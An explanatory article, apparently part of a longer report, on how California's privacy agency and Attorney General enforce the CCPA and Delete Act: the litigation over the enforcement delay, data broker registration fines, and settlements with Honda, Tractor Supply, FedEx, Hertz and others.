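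The CCPA's history also supports the agency's position. In 2018 the Legislature barred the Attorney General from suing until 1 July 2020 or six months after he published final regulations, whichever came first. Legislators therefore knew how to tie enforcement to the completion of rules, but they did not let late rules delay it indefinitely. The Attorney General began enforcing the CCPA on 1 July 2020, about six weeks before his regulations took effect, so businesses had no guaranteed year to prepare then either.

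The Chamber still had a reasonable complaint about fairness, because the agency missed the law's deadline and suffered no real consequence. Businesses had more than ten months with the first rules before the agency could enforce them, but only because of the order that the Court of Appeal overturned. Under the appeal judges' reading of the law, businesses would have had about three months. The Court of Appeal left the lower court free to consider ordering the agency to finish the remaining rules sooner, but that would not give businesses longer to comply. The judges also noted that the Chamber had waited nine months after the missed deadline to sue. The Chamber replied that the agency had made clear only in February 2023 that it would not postpone enforcement.

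The decision immediately restored the agency's full enforcement power, seven weeks before the delay would have ended. Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, said voters had not intended businesses "to pick and choose which privacy rights to honor", according to Kilpatrick's *Recent Decision from the California Third District Court of Appeals*.

The ruling mattered more for rules the agency had not yet written. On 20 February 2024 the Chamber asked the California Supreme Court to review the case. The Chamber warned that the agency could now enforce future rules, including those on artificial intelligence, as soon as it issued them. CalChamber (2024) told its members that businesses might get a month's notice or less. The Chamber also objected that the Court of Appeal had demanded "explicit and forceful language" before it would recognise a duty to delay enforcement. It argued that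 drafters of laws would now have to anticipate every way an agency might ignore its obligations.

The Supreme Court denied the petition on 24 April 2024, as its *Results from the petition conference of 4/24/2024* (2024) show. The denial left the Court of Appeal's decision standing as a precedent, but did not mean that the justices agreed with its reasoning. By then the date Arguelles had set for the first rules had also passed.

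On two of the three remaining subjects, the agency chose to give businesses more than the year that the Chamber had failed to win in court, so the sudden enforcement the Chamber feared did not follow. The 2025 regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using ADMT for important decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements. The first reports on cybersecurity audits are not due until April 2028.

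## The first investigations and fines

The agency gained the power to enforce the CCPA on 1 July 2023 but imposed no fines until November 2024. By November 2026 it had brought 17 cases against data brokers, mostly for failing to register with the state, and at least eight against other businesses. Most of those other businesses had made it difficult or impossible for people to stop the sale or sharing of their personal information.

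### Complaints and sweeps

The agency opened an online complaint portal soon after its enforcement powers began. It received 866 complaints by the end of 2023 and 3,797 by the end of 2024, according to its 2024 annual report. Its 2025 report puts the total at more than 10,000. The agency advertised privacy rights across the state in 2024 and 2025, so complaints may have increased because more people knew where to complain rather than because companies broke the law more often.

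Agency staff review every complaint but do not resolve individual disputes. They use complaints to decide whom to investigate and to spot trends, so a person who complains may eventually see the company fined but will get no money from the agency.

The agency also investigates whole industries or practices without waiting for complaints, in what it calls "sweeps". On 31 July 2023 it announced the first, a review of carmakers and the technology in internet-connected vehicles, as Bloomberg Law's *Connected Cars Spark First Probe By California Privacy Agency* (2023) reported. These vehicles can record their drivers' locations and film people inside and nearby.

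The agency began a sweep of unregistered data brokers in October 2024. In September 2025 the agency joined the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut in looking for businesses that ignored the Global Privacy Control browser setting. That November it joined an international review of websites and apps used by children.

### Why data brokers paid the first fines

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them. The CCPA's right to delete covers only information that a business collected directly from the person, so it often does not apply to brokers. Most people also do not know which brokers hold their data.

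The Delete Act, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, was meant to solve both problems. It gave the agency the state's data broker registry and required it to build a single tool for deletion requests by January 2026. Brokers must register by 31 January each year, pay a fee and disclose the kinds of information they collect. The agency registered 543 brokers in 2024.

The deletion tool, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), opened on schedule. Once a Californian proves residency and submits one request, every registered broker must delete the information it holds about that person, unless an exemption applies. Brokers must check the platform for requests at least every 45 days. To help pay for the registry and the platform, the board raised the annual registration fee from $400 to $6,600 for 2025, according to Cooley's *CPPA Adopts Data Broker Registration Regulations, Begins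 Delete Action Enforcement*.

A broker that stays off the registry never receives deletion requests, so the agency had good reason to enforce registration before the platform opened. Failure to register was also much easier to prove than most privacy violations. The agency had to show that a company was a data broker and had missed the deadline, and it could confirm the missed deadline from its own registry. The Delete Act sets the fine at $200 for each day of delay, which leaves little room to dispute the amount.

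The agency announced its first two penalties on 14 November 2024, two weeks after the sweep was announced. Growbots, a sales platform in San Francisco, had registered 177 days late and paid $35,400. UpLead, which sells business contact data, was 172 days late and paid $34,400, according to WilmerHale's *CPPA Enforces Data Broker Rules* (2024). Frankfurt Kurnit's *'Tis the Season* reported that in December Infillion paid $54,200 and The Data Group paid $46,600. The four fines totaled $170,600.

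Media Alliance predicted in 2020 that the agency would pursue easy cases and small companies. The first fines partly fit this prediction, but later cases involved S&P Global and Clarivate, both large information companies. The penalties were also large compared with the $400 registration fee. Growbots paid nearly 90 times that amount.

For a large broker, though, $200 a day may be a minor expense, because the fine does not depend on how many people are in its database. SalesIntel, a Virginia company, offers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile numbers. According to CalPrivacy (2026), it paid $36,400 in August 2026, only $1,000 more than Growbots.

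In February 2025, a broker that advertised its ability to find "scary amounts of information" about people agreed to shut down instead of paying the agency a large penalty. Accurate Append, a broker in Washington state, registered only after investigators contacted it, and paid $55,400. The agency created a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force in late 2025. In one of the strike force's first cases, a Nevada marketing firm had to pay $56,600 in fines and overdue fees, Orrick reported.

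It is hard to tell how much these cases improved registration, partly because nobody knows how many brokers remain unregistered. The agency reported 543 registered brokers for 2024 and "more than 500" for 2025, so the registry did not noticeably grow. The much higher fee may have pushed some companies out of the business while enforcement led others to register.

### How the board fined Honda $632,500

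On 7 March 2025 the board approved a settlement with American Honda Motor Co., the agency's first penalty under the CCPA. Its earlier fines had all come under the Delete Act. The agency had opened the Honda investigation on the day it announced the connected vehicle sweep, but the case it brought 19 months later concerned Honda's websites, not the data its cars collected.

Honda used one web form for five kinds of privacy request. People had to give their first and last names, street address, city, state, zip code, email address and phone number, even if they only wanted to opt out of the sale of their information. Honda checked their answers against its records before processing the request.

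The CCPA allows businesses to verify a person's identity before disclosing, correcting or deleting information, because an impostor could steal or destroy someone's records. Opting someone else out of data sales does little or no harm, so for an opt-out a business may ask only for the information it needs to find the person in its systems. Honda demanded eight pieces of information when it generally needed only two, according to the agency's order, *In the Matter of American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2025).

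Californians can also authorise someone else to opt out for them. Honda made consumers who did this confirm directly that they had given permission, although the law lets a business ask only the representative for signed proof.

Honda's cookie controls had a similar problem, requiring two clicks to turn off advertising cookies but only one to turn them back on. The agency's regulations require "symmetry in choice", meaning that the more private option cannot take longer or be harder to use than the less private one. Honda also shared personal information with advertising companies but could not produce the contracts that the CCPA requires to protect it.

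The order ties $382,500 of the fine to 153 consumers whose requests Honda mishandled between 1 July and 23 September 2023. That is $2,500 each, then the maximum for an unintentional violation, as Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* pointed out.

| What Honda did | Consumers | Fine at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded more information than necessary | 119 | $297,500 |
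| Refused requests by requiring identity checks | 20 | $50,000 |
| Required people to confirm their representative's permission | 14 | $35,000 |
| Total | 153 | $382,500 |

The order does not explain the other $250,000. That amount presumably covers the cookie controls and the missing contracts, which affected people the agency could not count as easily.

The statute doesn't make clear how to count violations, and Honda's case gives the first good evidence of how the agency does it. Michael Macko, then head of enforcement, said the agency would "tally fines based on the number of violations", according to the agency's press release (2025). But the agency counted conservatively, since the order covers conduct from January 2023 to November 2024 and the 153 consumers come from only 12 weeks of that period. Honda also sold or shared information about at least 100,000 consumers or households a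 year. At $2,500 for each, the maximum fine would have been $250 million.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to settle before the agency starts counting differently. Macko said the result reflected Honda's early cooperation. Honda did not admit breaking the law and gave up its right to a hearing and an appeal, so no judge has decided whether the agency's method of counting was correct.

The 12 weeks also fell while the Sacramento court's order was blocking enforcement of the agency's new regulations. The agency based its Honda order on both those regulations and the statute, so its win in the Court of Appeal probably strengthened its case against Honda.

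Honda had to separate opt-outs from requests that need identity checks, add a "Reject All" button to its cookie controls and retrain staff. It also had to consult a website design specialist and, for five years, publish figures on how it handles privacy requests. Honda has sold hundreds of thousands of vehicles and other products in California since 2020, so these changes may matter more to it than the fine.

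### Opt-outs that did not work

The clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid $345,178 two months later. Its system for privacy requests failed for 40 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Fines Clothing Retailer $345,000* (2025). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Suit Settled* reported that even when the system worked, anyone who wanted to opt out had to send a photograph of themselves holding an identity document. Todd Snyder had bought its privacy software from another company, but Macko said that businesses using such software still had to check that it worked.

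The next case began with a complaint from one person in Placerville. Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, had a link on its website labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The link led to a form, but filling it in did not stop advertising trackers from sending people's data to other companies. Tractor Supply also ignored opt-out preference signals until July 2024. Its privacy policy, last updated in 2021, did not properly explain people's rights.

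According to Hunton, Tractor Supply at first resisted the investigation, arguing that the agency could not look into conduct from before its 2023 regulations. It settled in September 2025 for $1.35 million, the amount set in the order, *In the Matter of Tractor Supply Company* (2025), although the agency's 2025 report gives the fine as $1.2 million. Unlike Honda's order, Tractor Supply's does not link the fine to a number of affected consumers, so other companies cannot use it to estimate the fine for a similar violation.

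On 27 February 2026 the board decided cases against two more companies. PlayOn Sports, which sells digital tickets for school events, agreed to pay $1.1 million. About 1,400 California schools used its platform, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*. Some events accepted no other tickets, so families could not avoid its trackers by buying elsewhere. Alston & Bird noted that PlayOn had run only one targeted advertising campaign in the two years the case covered, but the agency still treated its use of trackers as selling and sharing data. The board also fined Ford for adding unnecessary steps to its opt-out process.

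In August the agency brought its first CCPA case against a data broker. LocateSmarter, based in Iowa, had registered late and required people to give part of their Social Security number to opt out. It paid a combined $116,490 under the CCPA and the Delete Act, although it had received only a handful of opt-out requests, according to Willkie (2026). LocateSmarter admitted the findings, which Honda had refused to do.

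On 10 November 2026, the agency announced its largest fine so far. Federal Express agreed to pay $2.975 million to settle claims that it had falsely said it did not sell or share personal information, ignored opt-out preference signals and offered cookie controls that did not work properly. Its privacy request form, like Tractor Supply's, also did not apply to online trackers. The agency's announcement, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), adds that the CCPA protects people even when they use a website for business.

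A week later, Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that it failed to process opt-out preference signals and made opting out unnecessarily difficult. The car rental company must now test its opt-out tools every three months and publish how many requests come from browser signals. The same day, the board ordered the outdoor clothing company Filson to stop selling or sharing data from people's devices with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies. Filson paid only $217,987 because its financial records showed it could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine, according to *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

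Nearly all of these cases involve obstructed or ignored opt-outs. These may well be the most common violation, but they are also among the easiest to find, because investigators can visit a website with Global Privacy Control switched on and see whether advertising trackers still load. They cannot see from outside whether a company deleted someone's records or used them for a purpose it never disclosed. Of the complaints the agency had received by the end of 2024, 57% involved the right to delete and 42% involved opt-outs (some involved both), so the fines do not closely match what people complained about.

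The fines also do not show whether companies are complying better with the law. The conduct in the Tractor Supply and PlayOn cases dated from 2023 and 2024, before the board fined Honda, so neither company had ignored that warning. Checking a random sample of websites every year would be a better test. Such checks will become more important in January 2027, when the California Opt Me Out Act begins to require every browser to offer an opt-out signal. Many more people will then be able to send the kind of request that FedEx and Hertz, according to the agency, failed to honour.

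### The Attorney General's record

The Attorney General was enforcing the CCPA long before the agency could. Rob Bonta announced the first public settlement in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that included its failure to honor Global Privacy Control. After the agency's enforcement powers began, he settled with DoorDash for $375,000 and the games company Tilting Point for $500,000 in 2024. Settlements with Healthline ($1.55 million), Sling TV ($530,000) and the games company Jam City ($1.4 million) followed in 2025, and one with Disney ($2.75 million) in February 2026. Most of these later cases also involved missing or ineffective opt-outs.

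In May 2026 Bonta, the agency and several district attorneys secured a $12.75 million civil penalty from General Motors over its sharing of data from connected vehicles. That is more than the agency's fines against Honda, Todd Snyder, Tractor Supply, PlayOn, LocateSmarter, FedEx, Hertz and Filson, which total about $8.3 million. The case also addressed what carmakers do with driving data, which was the subject of the agency's first sweep but was not part of the Honda case.

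Apart from the General Motors settlement, the two enforcers' penalties are similar in size. Bonta's other settlements since July 2023 range from $375,000 to $2.75 million, and the agency has fined companies outside the data broker industry up to $2.975 million. The agency started more slowly, with no CCPA penalty in its first 20 months of enforcement. But from March 2025 to November 2026 it brought at least nine CCPA cases of its own, including LocateSmarter's, while Bonta announced five settlements, including the joint one with General Motors.

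The agency has added many cases, but so far they closely resemble the ones the Attorney General was already bringing. Its work on data brokers is more distinctive because the Delete Act gave it a registry to enforce and a deletion tool to run. The General Motors case suggests that the two offices can work together on a large investigation without the Attorney General using his power to halt the agency's work. District attorneys also took part in that case, but their participation does not show whether they can enforce the CCPA themselves, because they can also sue under California's general consumer protection laws.
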